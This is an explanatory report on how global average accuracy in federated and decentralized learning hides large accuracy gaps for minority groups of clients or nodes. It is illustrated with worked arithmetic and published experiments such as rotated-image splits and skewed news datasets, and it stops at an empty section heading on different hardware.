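# Why global average accuracy hides gaps for minority groups in federated and decentralized training, and how to expose them

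## What federated and decentralized training are, and what a global accuracy averages

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the phones, hospitals or companies that hold it. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the updated copy to a server, which merges the copies and sends the result back. In decentralized learning there is no server, so participants send their models directly to a few neighbours and average the models they receive. In both cases, developers usually summarize the outcome with one number, the share of test items the model labels correctly across the whole network, which is called its accuracy. Researchers compute this average in several ways, and two of them can give results 25 percentage points apart on the same test data.

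### One round of FedAvg

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on phone data, such as photos and typed messages, that is useful but too private or too large to collect. They noted that no single user's data represents the population and that some users produce far more data than others, and both properties matter for the rest of this report.

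Federated Averaging (FedAvg) works in rounds. Suppose there are $K$ participants, called clients. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and the clients hold $n$ in total.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch $b$ it nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the model's error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error) and $\eta$ the size of the step. It may go through its data several times.
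3. The client uploads the parameters it ends up with, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The server takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The published formula sums over all $K$ clients. In practice, when only some of them train, the server divides by the total number of examples those clients hold, so the weights still add up to one.

A client with ten times the data therefore gets ten times the weight in the average. These weights are used because training aims to minimize $f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average loss on client $k$'s data. This sum equals the average loss over all clients' examples pooled together. If every client took a single step using all its data, the weighted average of the resulting models would exactly equal the model after one step on the pooled data. FedAvg keeps the weights but lets clients take many steps between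 averages, because phones are limited much more by communication than by computation. With many steps, the averaged model no longer exactly matches the one that training on the pooled data would produce.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models, each on a separate sample of 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than either one when they had started from the same parameters. FedAvg depends on a shared starting point, which the server provides by sending out the same model at the start of every round.

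### One round of D-PSGD

A server that talks to every participant can become a bottleneck. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, studied a method that avoids it, decentralized parallel stochastic gradient descent, or D-PSGD. The participants, here called nodes, form a network in which each has a fixed set of neighbours. Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Decentralized Learning*, describe a round as training, exchange and mixing. Node $i$ first takes a step (or several) on a sample $\xi_i$ of its own data:

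$$x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^t - \gamma \nabla F_i(x_i^t; \xi_i)$$

Here $x_i^t$ stands for the node's model parameters in round $t$, and $\gamma$ for the step size. The node sends the result to its neighbours, receives theirs, and mixes:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\, x_j^{t+1/2}$$

The number $W_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$'s model. It is zero if the two are not connected, and each node's weights add up to one. A common choice is equal weights, so a node with four neighbours gives one fifth to each of their models and one fifth to its own. (Lian and colleagues mix first and add the training step afterwards, but they note that the order can be swapped without harm to their analysis.)

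Epidemic Learning, a later variant introduced by de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), changes each node's neighbours every round. Each node sends its model to a new random sample of the other nodes, seven out of 95 in the main experiments. It then averages the models it receives with its own, all at equal weight.

D-PSGD and Epidemic Learning differ from FedAvg in two ways that affect evaluation. First, they don't weight nodes by how much data they hold. Both aim to minimize $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(x)$, where $n$ is now the number of nodes and $f_i$ is the expected loss on node $i$'s data, so a clinic with 50 scans counts as much as a hospital with 5,000. Second, training ends with one model per node. Lian and colleagues output the unweighted average of these models and show that the models converge towards one another, so any one can stand in for the rest. Biswas and colleagues add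 a final round in which every node shares its model with every other. Without a merging step of this kind, an accuracy for the network is an average over models as well as over test items.

### Feature skew and label skew

The choice of average matters because data differ across participants in several ways. If each participant's data were a random sample from one common source, the model would do about equally well for all of them, and the choice would hardly matter.

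*Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) defines feature skew as a difference between participants in $P(x)$, the distribution of the inputs. Biswas and colleagues give the example of hospitals that jointly train a tumour detector but use two brands of scanner. Tumours may be equally common at every hospital, but their contrast with the surrounding tissue depends on the scanner.

Under label skew, clients differ in $P(y)$, the frequency of each label. To create an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues took the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and sorted them by digit. They then cut the sorted list into 200 pieces of 300 images and gave two pieces to each of 100 clients, so most clients had examples of only two digits.

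The terms are not quite settled. Vicente et al. use a separate term, "feature concept skew", for inputs that differ within a label while the labels stay equally common, which is strictly what happens with the scanners. *ProFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning, doesn't make this distinction and counts the same letters in different handwriting as feature skew. It also lists quantity skew, where some clients hold much more data than others. Quantity skew makes the various averages differ, but only when accuracy also differs between large and small clients.

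### Three quantities under one name

*FLAM* (2026), a paper on evaluation in federated learning, distinguishes three kinds of testing. The coordinator can test a model on its own test set, the participants can test it on theirs, or, in cross-site testing, every participant can test every model. The coordinator's test gives a single accuracy, while the participants' tests give a list of accuracies that someone then has to average.

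Take the coordinator's case first. With a single pooled test set $T$, the accuracy is

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\text{items in } T \text{ that the model labels correctly}}{|T|}$$

*FairGFL* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure for models trained on networks of linked items, such as scientific papers and their citations, that are split among clients. It measures the global model's accuracy on a held-out global test set. The formula has no term for individual clients, so the figure reflects accuracy on a client's data only as far as the items in $T$ resemble that data. In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on posts by more than 500,000 social-network users and tested it on 100,000 posts by other people.

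The participants' results can instead go into a mean weighted by data size. Writing $A_k$ for the accuracy on client $k$'s data and $n_k$ for the number of its items,

$$A_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_{k} n_k A_k}{\sum_{k} n_k}$$

*Clust-PSI-PFL* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Elbamby and colleagues, 2025) uses "global accuracy" in this sense. The method sorts clients into clusters with similar label frequencies and trains one model per cluster, so the weighted mean combines the results of several models.

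The pooled figure and the weighted mean are often the same number. Since $n_k A_k$ is the count of correct answers at client $k$, the weighted mean is all correct answers divided by all items. This equals the pooled figure if all clients use one model and $T$ is their combined test sets. *FEDABOOST* (Kasthuri Arachchige, Boeva and Abghari, 2025) comes close to this case. It builds a global validation set from 20% of each client's unseen data, so large clients supply most of it. The two figures differ when $T$ comes from elsewhere, such as a benchmark's standard test set in which every label is equally common, or when the weights are training-set sizes and the test sets have other proportions.

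Or the evaluator can count every client once:

$$A_{\text{unweighted}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k$$

In *When More Parameters Hurt*, Naseer and Shoaib (2026) compare the worst-served client with this mean. They train news-topic classifiers across ten clients and compute each $A_k$ on the examples in a shared test set whose topics occur in that client's training data. In their most uneven split, one client holds 118 of the 120,000 training examples and another holds 34,742. The unweighted mean gives the smallest client a weight of 10%, whereas weighting by training data would give it 0.1%.

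Papers can use the same accuracy label for different formulas. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) reports a "local" accuracy that weights clients by the size of their test sets, and a "global" accuracy that uses a shared test set and gives equal weight to the classes within each client and then to the clients. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use "global" for an average weighted by data, so the "global" columns in the two papers measure different things.

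Many developers probably never consciously choose how to average results, because their software has a default. Strategies in Flower, a widely used federated learning framework, weight results by each client's number of examples unless the developer specifies something else, according to its documentation page *how to aggregate evaluation results*. Vector Institute's *Source code for fl4health.strategies.aggregate_utils* offers both a weighted and a uniform average, and uses the weighted one by default.

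### A worked example

Three clients share a model and hold 900, 50 and 50 test items. The model scores 90%, 50% and 40% on these sets, answering 810, 25 and 20 items correctly.

The weighted mean is 855 correct answers out of 1,000, or 85.5%. The unweighted mean is (90 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 60%. An evaluator might also combine the two small clients into one group, for example because they use the same scanner, and treat the large client as another. The combined group then scores 45 out of 100, and the mean of the two groups is (90 + 45) / 2 = 67.5%.

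| Average | Weight of the large client | Weight of each small client | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by test items | 90% | 5% | 85.5% |
| Unweighted over clients | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60% |
| Unweighted over the two groups | 50% | 25% | 67.5% |

All three results describe the same model and the same thousand answers. The weights also determine how much an improvement at each client raises the mean. If the model gained ten points at the client where it now scores 40%, the weighted mean would rise by half a point, the unweighted mean by 3.3 points and the group mean by 2.5. A ten-point gain at the large client, which would bring its score to 100%, would raise the weighted mean by nine points, the unweighted mean by 3.3 and the group mean by five. A developer who tunes a model to raise the weighted mean therefore has little reason to work on the other clients rather than the large one.

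Weighting by data favours whoever holds the most data. Equal client weights favour small clients, relative to the data they hold, and equal group weights favour small groups. The last two are easy to confuse. If a hundred hospitals have equally large test sets, and ninety use one brand of scanner and ten use another, the weighted and unweighted means over hospitals are identical, and both give the ten hospitals a combined weight of 10%. Equal client weights therefore don't help a minority that consists of few clients rather than small ones. Only an average over groups would raise the minority's weight to a half, and it requires the evaluator to know which group each hospital belongs to.

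These averages are all valid. The weighted mean is the probability that the model is right about an item drawn at random from the whole network, which is useful for estimating, for example, the total number of misread scans. The unweighted mean is the probability that the model is right about an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen client. This is closer to what a hospital would want to know before joining if it did not know how it compared with the others.

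### Why evaluators like a single figure

Computing a single accuracy figure requires little communication. A server with its own test set does not need to contact any clients, and for either mean over clients, each client sends back at most an accuracy and a count.

Having one accuracy per model also makes papers comparable, because it gives methods a common target. McMahan and colleagues measured speed by the number of communication rounds needed to reach a target accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FedAvg reached 85% after 2,000 rounds, where ordinary training with one exchange per step would have needed 99,000. De Vos and colleagues compared the amount of communication instead. One version of Epidemic Learning needed 4.12 GiB to reach 64.32% on CIFAR-10, while D-PSGD with fixed neighbours needed 7.03 GiB. Naseer and Shoaib find that average accuracy across clients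 is still the dominant metric in federated work on language.

Finally, overall accuracy can be computed without group labels. The server in a federated network often has no record of which scanner a hospital uses or which dialect a phone's owner speaks, and collecting these facts may compromise the privacy that people chose federated training to protect.

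## How an average hides a large gap

In the worked example, a client with 40% accuracy hardly affected the weighted mean because it held only 5% of the test items. Any small group has little effect on the mean for the same reason, and one line of algebra gives the size of that effect.

### The arithmetic for two groups

Suppose an average covers a majority group with accuracy $A_{\text{maj}}$ and a minority group with accuracy $A_{\text{min}}$, and the minority has a share $p$ of the total weight. Then

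$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{maj}} + p\,A_{\text{min}} = A_{\text{maj}} - p\,(A_{\text{maj}} - A_{\text{min}})$$

The average accuracy is below the majority's by only $p$ times the accuracy gap between the two groups, where $p$ is the minority's share. If that share is 1/16 and the gap is 32 percentage points, the average is two points below the majority's accuracy and 30 points above the minority's.

The value of $p$ depends on how the average is computed. It is the minority's share of the clients in an unweighted mean over clients, and its share of the test items in a mean weighted by test items. It can also depend on what the test set contains. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (2025) uses "average global test accuracy" as its main metric, testing every node's model on data from the whole network and then averaging the scores over the nodes.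 If one in sixteen of those test items resembles the minority's data, the minority has a weight of 1/16 in every node's score. Even a full list of the nodes' scores would not reveal the gap, because each score already mixes the two groups.

With more than two groups, the average is the sum of each group's accuracy times its weight. The two-group formula still works for any one group if the evaluator treats all the other groups combined as the majority.

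### How little an average guarantees

An evaluator who knows only $A$ and $p$ can work out how badly the minority might be doing. Solving the formula for the minority's accuracy gives

$$A_{\text{min}} = \frac{A - (1-p)\,A_{\text{maj}}}{p}$$

The majority's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the minority's cannot be negative, so

$$A_{\text{min}} \ge \max\left(0,\ \frac{A-(1-p)}{p}\right)$$

In the worst case, all of the model's errors fall on the minority, whose error rate is then $1/p$ times the overall error rate. For a minority with a share of $p = 1/16$, a model with an average accuracy of 93.75% could get every minority item wrong. At an average of 95%, the overall error rate is 5% and the minority's could be as high as 80%, so its accuracy could be as low as 20%. At an average of 99%, the minority's accuracy is at least 84%.

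| Minority's share | Guaranteed by an average of 90% | By 95% | By 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1/4 | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 1/8 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 1/16 | 0% | 20% | 84% |
| 1/100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To guarantee 90% accuracy to a group with a share of 1/16, the average would have to reach 99.375%.

These are worst cases, because a real model will also make mistakes on the majority's data. An evaluator who also knows the majority's accuracy can use the formula to calculate the minority's exactly, but the calculation magnifies small errors. At a share of 1/16, the minority's accuracy is 16 times the average minus 15 times the majority's accuracy. Suppose a developer reports an average of 70% and a majority accuracy of 72%, both rounded to whole numbers. The formula gives 40% for the minority, but because of the rounding it could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Getting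 a reliable figure requires testing the minority separately.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examines the more general problem of how high a model's average loss can be in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The evaluator chooses which attributes, such as age or race, may define a subpopulation. If the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, and any set of items may count as a subpopulation, the highest possible average loss is the bound above, which is the overall error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 100%.

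Li and colleagues also work in reverse, fixing the highest tolerable loss and looking for the smallest share at which every subpopulation stays within it. For a model with 95% average accuracy and a tolerable error rate of 20%, that share is a quarter. The average alone can't guarantee that a smaller group stays within the limit. Considering only subpopulations defined by a few attributes usually gives a less pessimistic answer, but the evaluator then needs those attributes for every test item.

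### An experiment with upside-down images

The bound gives the largest possible gap. Biswas and colleagues measured the actual gap in training with standard decentralized methods as they made one group progressively smaller.

They used 32 nodes and CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images fall into ten equally common classes. Each node received the same number of images from each class, about 1,560 in all. The researchers then turned the images at some nodes upside down, which produces feature skew without label skew. They tried three splits between upright and upside-down nodes: 16:16, 24:8 and 30:2. The nodes in each group shared one test set, turned the same way as their training images.

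The model was a small image classifier with about 120,000 parameters, trained for 1,200 rounds. In each round, every node took ten training steps on batches of eight images and exchanged models with four others. According to the master's thesis behind the paper, *Enhancing Fairness in Decentralized Learning with Clustering-based Personalization of Models* (Trinca, 2024), the results are averages over four runs with different random seeds, and the overall accuracy is the mean over all nodes. Every node has the same amount of data, so weighting this mean by data would not change it, as with the hundred equally large hospitals.

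The results for Epidemic Learning (EL) were as follows. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives each group half the weight.

| Split | Majority | Minority | Gap in points | Overall | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:16 | 64.03% | 63.80% | 0.23 | 63.91% | 63.9% |
| 24:8 | 69.13% | 54.76% | 14.37 | 65.53% | 61.9% |
| 30:2 | 71.99% | 38.77% | 33.22 | 69.91% | 55.4% |

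As the minority shrinks, overall accuracy rises by six points while the minority's accuracy falls by 25. Someone who saw only the overall column would think the third network had the best model.

In the 30:2 split, thirty nodes have 71.99% accuracy and two have 38.77%, so overall accuracy is (30 × 71.99 + 2 × 38.77) / 32 = 69.91%. The gap between the groups is 33.22 points, but it lowers the average only 2.08 points below the majority's accuracy because the minority makes up 1/16 of the nodes. From the overall figure alone, a reader could work out that the majority's accuracy was between 67.9% and 74.6%, but the minority's could be anything from zero to 100%.

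The 16:16 split is a control. When half the nodes have upside-down images, both groups do equally well, so these images are inherently no harder to classify than upright ones. The minority does worse at the other splits because its kind of image is rarer in training. Its nodes contribute no less than the others, since every node has the same amount of data and does the same amount of training. EL's changing neighbours don't cause the gap either, because Biswas and colleagues also found a gap of more than 30 points at 30:2 with D-PSGD, where the neighbours stay fixed.

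The size of the gap can also change without much effect on the worst-off group. Trinca trained EL on three groups of 20, 10 and 2 nodes, whose images were rotated by 0, 90 and 180 degrees. Their accuracies were 66.13%, 58.50% and 39.54%, for an overall accuracy of 62.1%. That is almost eight points lower than in the 30:2 network because the other thirty nodes did worse, while the two nodes with upside-down images did slightly better.

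### Why the overall accuracy went up

Each group's accuracy changed between the 16:16 and the 30:2 split, and so did its share of the nodes in the average. The minority's share fell from 1/2 to 1/16, so its poor results counted for much less.

Holding the weights constant separates the two effects. With half the weight on each group, the average would have fallen 8.5 points, from 63.9% to 55.4%. Changing the weights to 15/16 and 1/16 then adds 14.5 points, raising the average to 69.9%.

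The exact split depends on which change is calculated first. If the weights change first, while the two groups still have almost the same accuracy, the new mix adds only 0.1 points and the changes in accuracy add 5.9. A common compromise is to average the results from the two orders, which gives a 7.3-point rise in the overall figure from the new mix and a 1.3-point fall from the changes in accuracy.

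So overall accuracy rose partly because the mix of nodes changed and partly because the majority's accuracy improved, from 64.03% to 71.99%. Biswas and colleagues attribute the majority's advantage to its larger amount of data, and the number of nodes with upright images did nearly double, from 16 to 30. A developer who compares two networks, or one network before and after new hospitals join, should use the same group weights for both. Otherwise the average can rise simply because the badly served group has become a smaller part of it.

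### How averages mislead comparisons between methods

Comparing methods on the same network keeps the mix of groups fixed, but the average still weights each group by its size. At the 30:2 split, the majority has fifteen times the minority's weight, so a one-point gain for the majority cancels a fifteen-point loss for the minority. For a minority share $p$, the ratio of weights is $(1-p)/p$, which is three at 24:8 and one when the groups are equal.

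Biswas and colleagues compared EL with several methods, including DAC and their own method, FACADE. In DAC, nodes adjust how much they exchange with one another according to how similar their data are. FACADE trains a separate set of final layers for each group. They repeated the comparison on two more collections of photographs, again rotating the images to create groups. They divided Imagenette's 9,469 images, in ten classes, among 24 nodes and Flickr-Mammals' 48,158 images, of 41 species, among 16.

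| Data and split | Method | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 24:8 | EL | 69.13% | 54.76% | 65.53% |
| | DAC | 69.88% | 51.30% | 65.24% |
| | FACADE | 71.61% | 66.81% | 70.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 30:2 | EL | 71.99% | 38.77% | 69.91% |
| | DAC | 72.21% | 34.94% | 69.88% |
| | FACADE | 73.32% | 59.96% | 72.48% |
| Imagenette, 20:4 | EL | 70.17% | 56.06% | 67.81% |
| | DAC | 69.05% | 50.93% | 66.03% |
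| | FACADE | 69.61% | 64.15% | 68.70% |
| Flickr-Mammals, 14:2 | EL | 64.92% | 49.71% | 63.02% |
| | DAC | 66.11% | 46.70% | 63.68% |
| | FACADE | 67.63% | 59.55% | 66.62% |

At 30:2 on CIFAR-10, EL and DAC have nearly the same overall accuracy, at 69.91% and 69.88%. DAC is almost four points less accurate for the minority, but it is 0.22 points more accurate for the majority, which offsets nearly all of that loss in the average.

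On Flickr-Mammals, DAC's overall accuracy is 0.66 points higher than EL's, but its minority accuracy is three points lower. This reversal in ranking is less certain than the tie on CIFAR-10, because DAC's minority accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.75 points across runs.

An average can also make a large improvement look small. At 30:2, FACADE's overall accuracy is only 2.57 points higher than EL's, but its accuracy for the minority is 21.19 points higher. A method that raised the majority's accuracy by 2.7 points and left the minority's unchanged would have produced the same overall gain. On Imagenette, the minority gained eight points but overall accuracy rose by only 0.89, partly because the majority did slightly worse than with EL.

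The effect is clearest across the three CIFAR-10 splits. On the 16:16 split, FACADE's accuracy is 69.50% for one group, 69.61% for the other, and 69.55% overall.

| Split | FACADE's lead over EL for the minority | FACADE's lead over EL overall |
|---|---|---|
| 16:16 | 5.81 points | 5.64 points |
| 24:8 | 12.05 points | 4.88 points |
| 30:2 | 21.19 points | 2.57 points |

Judged by overall accuracy, FACADE becomes less useful as the minority gets smaller. For the minority itself, the benefit almost quadruples.

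Targets based on an average have the same weakness. Biswas and colleagues measured how much data the nodes had to exchange before average accuracy across the network reached 63% on CIFAR-10. At the 30:2 split, a method could meet this target with 67.2% accuracy for the majority and zero for the minority. FACADE and DAC needed almost the same amount of communication at that split, although FACADE's final accuracy for the minority was 25 points higher.

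The problem also occurs in federated learning with a server. *CRAFT* (2026), which proposes a new way of combining clients' updates, notes that two global models with the same mean accuracy can behave very differently across clients. In its tests, several earlier methods had reasonable mean accuracy but a large gap between the best-served and worst-served clients. On CIFAR-10, the new method's accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients was more than three times that of the next-best method.

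### When the groups differ in other ways

A small group does not always have low accuracy. Biswas and colleagues also divided the 32 nodes into four groups and changed the colours of the images instead of rotating them. One group had greyscale images, one a sepia tint, one strongly saturated colours and one the originals. Even when the groups had 20, 6, 4 and 2 nodes, EL had decent accuracy for all four, and the differences between methods were small. For the sepia group, DAC was about half a point more accurate than FACADE.

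The smallest group here had two of the 32 nodes, as in the 30:2 experiment, so it had the same weight in the average. The researchers suggest that a colour filter leaves the shapes in a picture where they were, whereas a rotation forces the model to recognize them in a new orientation. Whether a gap exists depends on how the group's data differ, and the group's size affects how much of that gap the average can hide.

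In a further experiment with label skew, one group of nodes had only vehicle labels and the other only animal labels. At a 30:2 split, EL, DAC and FACADE ended with similar accuracy for the majority. For the minority, FACADE reached 51.2%, while EL and DAC fluctuated and never converged.

This last design also shows how much $p$ depends on whether the evaluator counts nodes or training images. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, all the same size, so the two minority nodes held at least 40% of the training images, whichever kind they were given. They would have had at least that share of the weight in a mean weighted by training data, but they had 6.25% in the mean over nodes.

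### Checking published figures

When a paper reports accuracy for both groups as well as overall, a reader can recover the weight of the minority:

$$p = \frac{A_{\text{maj}} - A}{A_{\text{maj}} - A_{\text{min}}}$$

If the minority weight implied by the averages does not match the stated group sizes, either the figures or the description is wrong. In the Imagenette results, for example, Biswas and colleagues describe their middle split as 16:8, which would give the minority a third of the weight. For EL they report 69.69% for the majority, 60.21% for the minority and 67.32% overall, and the formula gives a minority weight of exactly one quarter. The results for DAC and FACADE give the same weight. Trinca describes this split as 18:6 in the text and 16:8 in the table, and only 18:6 fits the averages. The mistake is harmless, but it would matter to anyone repeating the experiment.

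The formula does not catch every error. Some automatic text extractions of the paper move FACADE's 16:16 row on CIFAR-10 into the block for 24:8. A reader who trusted that row would conclude that FACADE had removed the gap at 24:8, when almost five points remained. Recomputing the average would not reveal the mistake, because the two accuracies in the misplaced row are nearly equal and their mean is nearly the same whatever the weights. Readers can find it only by comparing the extracted rows with the original table.

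A paper's text can also misreport group accuracy. The first version of the paper gave FACADE's accuracy for minority groups on CIFAR-10 as up to 73.3%, which matches its accuracy for the majority in the 30:2 setting. The later version gives 60.0% for imbalanced groups, which agrees with the table.

### How far the experiments generalize

The arithmetic holds for any model and any data, but the measured gaps come from a narrower set of conditions, above all artificial rotation. Rotation is convenient because the researchers know exactly which group each node belongs to, and because it leaves the labels and the content of the images unchanged. *DFCA* (2025), on another decentralized method that sorts nodes into clusters, describes rotation as common in this field and uses it on several datasets. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) still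 includes tests on rotated CIFAR-10. Agreement between such papers is therefore weak evidence about hospitals, whose scanners do not produce upside-down images. These experiments cannot show whether the difference between two brands of scanner would act more like a colour filter, which has little effect on accuracy, or more like a rotation.

The models were also small, with 120,000 to 310,000 parameters. Trinca writes that the aim was to study the method with a model suited to the available data, not to achieve the best possible accuracy. A larger model might learn both orientations well, and a developer who expected upside-down images could add rotated copies to the training data. On Flickr-Mammals, training stopped while all the methods were still improving, so more rounds might have changed those gaps.

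Finally, the networks had only 16 to 32 nodes, and the minority in the most uneven splits was only two or four nodes. A federated network of phones may have many thousands of participants, so a group making up 1/16 of them would have far more data than two nodes with 1,560 images each. The model might learn much more about such a group, even though the group's weight in the average would be the same.

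## Why ordinary training favours the majority

In the 30:2 experiment, the two nodes with upside-down images contributed as much as any other node but ended up with a much worse model, largely because of what the training algorithm minimizes. FedAvg minimizes the average loss over all the clients' examples, and the weighted mean accuracy usually gives each client about the same weight as that average does. D-PSGD and Epidemic Learning minimize the average loss over nodes, and evaluators usually report the mean accuracy over nodes. A small group therefore has the same small weight in the training objective and in the score.

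Suppose a minority makes up 1/16 of the data. A change to the model that lowers the majority's loss by 0.02 and raises the minority's by 0.2 still lowers the average loss by about 0.006, so training favours it. Average accuracy will probably rise too, because it usually improves as the loss falls. A developer can therefore use average accuracy to confirm that training has reduced its objective, but not to detect harm that the objective allows.

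### An example with one parameter

Imagine a model that consists of a single number, $w$. The best value for the majority is 0, the best value for the minority is 1, and each group's loss is the squared distance from its best value. If the minority has a share $p$, the average loss is

$$F(w) = (1-p)\,w^2 + p\,(w-1)^2$$

Its slope is $2(w-p)$, which is zero at $w = p$, so the best shared value for $p = 1/16$ is $1/16$. The majority's loss is then $(1/16)^2 = 1/256$ and the minority's is $(15/16)^2 = 225/256$, 225 times as large.

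At this point, each member of the minority pulls the model fifteen times as hard as each member of the majority, because the model is fifteen times as far from the minority's best value as from the majority's. But the majority has fifteen times as many members, so the pulls cancel. Choosing $w = 1/2$ would treat the groups equally, but it would more than quadruple the average loss. Ignoring the minority completely, with $w = 0$, would raise the average loss only from 15/256 to 16/256.

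| Minority's share | Best shared value | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.188 |
| 1/16 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.879 | 0.059 |

These shares match the three CIFAR-10 splits, and the pattern is the same. As the minority shrinks, the average improves while the minority's result gets worse.

The example exaggerates the conflict because its model has only one parameter, which can't be both 0 and 1. With a second parameter that affected only the minority's inputs, the model could reduce both losses to zero. A neural network has many parameters and can learn to treat two kinds of input differently. The conflict is likely to be worst when the model is small or when the inputs don't reveal which group they come from. Even without a conflict, a network has to learn the minority's patterns from fewer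 examples.

### The same compromise without a server

Nodes in a decentralized network reach the same compromise by repeated mixing. Suppose sixteen nodes all start at $w = 0$. Fifteen have a best value of 0 and one has a best value of 1. In each round, every node moves a tenth of the way to its own best value, then mixes by averaging its model with all the others. In the first round, the minority node moves to 0.1, and mixing brings it back to 0.1/16, or about 0.006. Over many rounds, all the nodes approach 1/16, or 0.0625. Near that point, local training moves the minority node up to about 0.156 each round, and mixing returns it to about 0.0625.

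With only a few neighbours, one round of mixing doesn't make all the models equal, but the mean over the network behaves in much the same way. If every node has four neighbours and all the weights are one fifth, each model also contributes a total weight of one to the next round. Mixing then leaves the mean $\bar{x}$ unchanged, and only the training steps move it:

$$\bar{x}^{t+1} = \bar{x}^t - \gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla F_i(x_i^t)$$

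This is close to ordinary training on the average loss over nodes, except that each node computes its gradient on its own slightly different model. In Epidemic Learning, the equation holds on average over the random choice of neighbours. The majority therefore keeps its advantage without a server, which is consistent with the large gaps Biswas and colleagues found with both methods.

### Unequal amounts of data and label skew

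Because FedAvg weights clients by how much data they have, even a single small client can become a minority. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, compared FedAvg on real medical data with a version that weights all hospitals equally. One dataset covers heart disease patients at four hospitals, each with 30 to 199 training records. Weighting by data raised the average accuracy over patients from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowered the accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%.

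The same change improved results on a second dataset, of skin images from six centres. Balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, rose from 49.6% to 54.8% overall and from 43.8% to 48.8% at the worst-served centre. Malkani suggests that large centres send less noisy updates. If so, giving them more weight can improve the model enough to outweigh the disadvantage to small centres.

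Naseer and Shoaib studied a more extreme case, in which clients differ greatly in both size and labels. They split AG News, a collection of news items on four topics, among the clients. The setting $\alpha$ controls the skew, and lower values make the split more uneven. Their most uneven split, at $\alpha = 0.1$, left the smallest client with only 118 training items, so FedAvg gave the largest client almost 300 times as much weight.

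The researchers compared two models. TextCNN is a small text classifier with 2.7 million parameters, trained from scratch. DistilBERT is a language model with 66 million parameters, already trained on books and Wikipedia. They froze DistilBERT's original parameters and trained only about 630,000 added ones, using a technique called LoRA. They repeated part of the comparison on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative.

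| Data | $\alpha$ | Model | Mean over clients | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.1 | TextCNN | 86.6% | 54.5% |
| | | DistilBERT | 80.8% | 30.7% |
| AG News | 0.5 | TextCNN | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| | | DistilBERT | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment140 | 0.1 | TextCNN | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| | | DistilBERT | 61.7% | 18.6% |
| Sentiment140 | 1.0 | TextCNN | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| | | DistilBERT | 81.1% | 81.1% |

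On AG News at the most uneven split, DistilBERT's worst client was 50 points below the mean, compared with 32 points for TextCNN. On Sentiment140, TextCNN had the larger gap. Naseer and Shoaib attribute the reversal to DistilBERT's pretraining, which they think helped more with tweets. This is not very convincing, because DistilBERT was pretrained partly on Wikipedia, which is probably closer to news items than to tweets.

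The mean was also misleading during training. DistilBERT's mean accuracy on AG News passed 75% by round 5, when the worst client was at 2%. From round 15 to round 50, the worst client's accuracy fluctuated between 15% and 32%. Naseer and Shoaib suspect that the small client partly adapts the model in each round and that averaging then overwrites those changes, much as mixing returns the minority node to 1/16.

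They also tried giving small clients more weight, by weighting each client's LoRA parameters in proportion to $(1/n_k)^\beta$, where $n_k$ is its number of examples. After 20 rounds, the worst client had 20.5% accuracy with FedAvg, 19.6% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 17.4% with $\beta = 0.5$. The paper describes 0.1 as the aggressive setting, but its formula makes 0.5 the stronger one, giving the smallest client about 17 times the weight of the largest, compared with 1.8 times at 0.1. Reweighting clearly didn't help, but the worst client's accuracy varied too much from round to round for these differences to show that it did harm.

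These results are tentative for other reasons too. Every run used the same random seed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a larger, pretrained model, because the two models had different optimizers and TextCNN made five passes over the local data per round while DistilBERT made one. The paper gives TextCNN's final worst-client accuracy as 54.5% in some places and 32.2% in others. The second figure is probably the gap, copied by mistake. If it were the accuracy, TextCNN's gap would be 54 points and the main finding on AG News would reverse.

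When the skew is milder, at $\alpha = 1$ or above, almost every client should hold examples of every label, so the researchers' method would test them all on the same items. A single shared model would then be equally accurate for every client, as DistilBERT is. But TextCNN has a 13-point gap on Sentiment140, so the researchers may not have tested the two models in the same way.

### Different hardware

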